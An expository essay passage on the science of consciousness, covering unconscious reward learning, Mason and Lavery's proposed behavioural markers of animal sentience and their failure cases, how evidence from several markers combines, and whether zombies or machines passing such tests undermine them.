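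In *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion*, Takarada and Nozaki (2018) did find an effect on grip. They showed people words about effort, either clearly or so briefly that they were barely visible, followed by clearly visible pleasant words. People then squeezed faster and harder. This is closer to Ziauddeen's result than to Bargh's, because the words made people try harder at something they already meant to do. There is fair evidence that unnoticed cues can strengthen people's pursuit of a goal they already have, but little evidence that such cues can give them a new goal.

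The lever-pressing for morphine is closer to the evidence Moncoucy and colleagues need, because the reward itself was not felt. In another experiment that Mason and Lavery describe, people adjusted the temperature of a plate under one hand. They believed their task was to keep it steady, but the apparatus was rewarding them for something else, such as tolerating more and more heat. They learned to do this whether or not they could report what was rewarding them. That counts against the claim that people must be aware of a reward to learn from it, although a person may feel a change in temperature without recognising it as a reward.

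Mason and Lavery propose a better test. Participants would be given a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One device would produce rewards too faint to notice, such as masked pictures of smiling faces, another would produce equally faint punishments, and the third would do nothing. If participants came to prefer the device that produced rewards, they would have learned a new action from a reward they did not feel.

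### Markers in animals

A marker of sentience is something an animal does that we take as a sign that it has feelings. Mason and Lavery check proposed markers against four groups that most scientists assume do not feel what they are responding to: plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. If any of these groups shows a proposed marker, that response does not require feeling.

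Many behaviours that seem to show conscious experience can't be used as evidence of it, because they also occur without a cerebrum or even a brain. Rats without a cerebrum cry out, lick an injury and attack its source, then go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. Chicks without a cerebrum follow a moving grain and peck at it accurately, so the pursuit that Hershberger relied on may require neither experience nor belief. A rat's spinal cord can learn to hold a leg up to avoid shocks, and then learns faster with the other leg. Mimosa leaves close less in response to a lit match after being sprayed with a local anaesthetic, so the fact that painkillers reduce a reaction is not enough to show pain.

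Other markers have held up so far. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, can still reach around an obstacle there, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it is shown. This suggests that holding information in working memory needs awareness, although researchers dispute this too. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, by Vadillo, Soto and colleagues, says that some studies have found working memory for unseen stimuli but that none has demonstrated it decisively.

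Learning a wholly new action for a reward is another candidate marker of sentience, as is second-order conditioning, in which a cue itself becomes a reward or punishment. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that using such cues to learn new actions requires sentience. Mason and Lavery point out that an experimenter could test this by repeatedly pairing a harmless touch with a shock to a rat whose spinal cord has been cut. If the cord then learned to avoid the touch without the shock, this form of learning would also fail as a marker.

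Animals can also report their internal states in a limited way. Researchers trained rats to press one lever after a dose of a drug that causes anxiety and a different lever at other times. When the rats later met a cat, they pressed the drug lever. They might have been using a bodily state as a signal without feeling anxious, just as pigeons without a cerebrum can use a coloured light to decide whether to peck. Mason and Lavery suggest imposing a delay, penalising wrong answers and letting the rat decline to answer if it is unsure.

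An engineer could object that a machine could do all of this. A program can store a signal for two seconds, treat a learned cue as a reward or decline to answer when its confidence is low. To pass another test, it would only need another component. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has passed the mirror test, which Mason and Lavery consider strong evidence that it is aware of what it sees and of its own movements. But a robot with a camera could also detect that the movements in the mirror match its own. And even if the fish has these experiences, they are no evidence that it can feel pain, because people can lose one kind of experience and keep the rest.

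The usual reply is that several markers together are better evidence than any one of them. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that an animal has feelings. It then passes three tests, and an animal with feelings is three times as likely to pass each one as an animal without them. If the tests are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. But if a single unfeeling mechanism would enable an animal to pass all three, the second and third tests add nothing, and the probability is only 25%. Several tests are therefore most useful when they have little in common apart from their supposed link to experience.

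A rat's brain also has much in common with ours and shares its evolutionary origin, so if a rat and a person pass the same test, they probably do it in similar ways. If our success involves experience, this is a reason to think the rat's does too. The same reason doesn't apply to a machine built to pass the test, so a given score can reasonably be treated as stronger evidence of experience in a rat than in a machine. This reply works only if experience is involved in the human case, which the experiments with masked symbols were meant to establish.

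### If experience changes nothing

Some philosophers think that experience would separate a person from a thermostat even if it had no effect on behaviour. David Chalmers has argued for this using zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but feel nothing. A woman's zombie twin would walk to the same bakery and say that she was hungry. If such a twin is possible, a full physical description of the woman leaves out her experience, a property that the thermostat presumably lacks altogether. By Adler's definition, one such property is enough for a difference in kind. This difference would also matter morally, because the twin could not suffer.

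The difference between the woman and her twin would not be a difference in kind in the narrower sense that matters for goals. That sense requires a property that changes how behaviour must be explained, and whatever explains the woman's walk to the bakery would explain her twin's equally well.

Dennett, who called zombies preposterous, would go further and deny that the two differ at all. If no observation could ever tell them apart, the claim that one feels hunger and the other doesn't has no empirical content. The woman could object that she can tell, because she feels her own hunger. But if the feeling has no effects, it isn't what makes her say so, and her twin would say the same thing with the same conviction. She may still know that she is hungry simply by feeling it, but she could not offer that knowledge as evidence to anyone else. It would also be strange if people's feelings had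 never affected what they said about them.

The objection that claims about experience have no empirical content applies only if experience has no effects. The claim that people cannot learn a new action from a reward they don't feel could be false, and Mason and Lavery's test with the lever, button and switch would be one way to check. Moncoucy and colleagues set zombies aside as a merely logical possibility, because an unfeeling creature with our abilities would have needed a different evolutionary history. That argument is reasonable for rats and people, who share an evolutionary history, but it helps less with machines, because a machine that passes the tests for belief and desire does have a different history.
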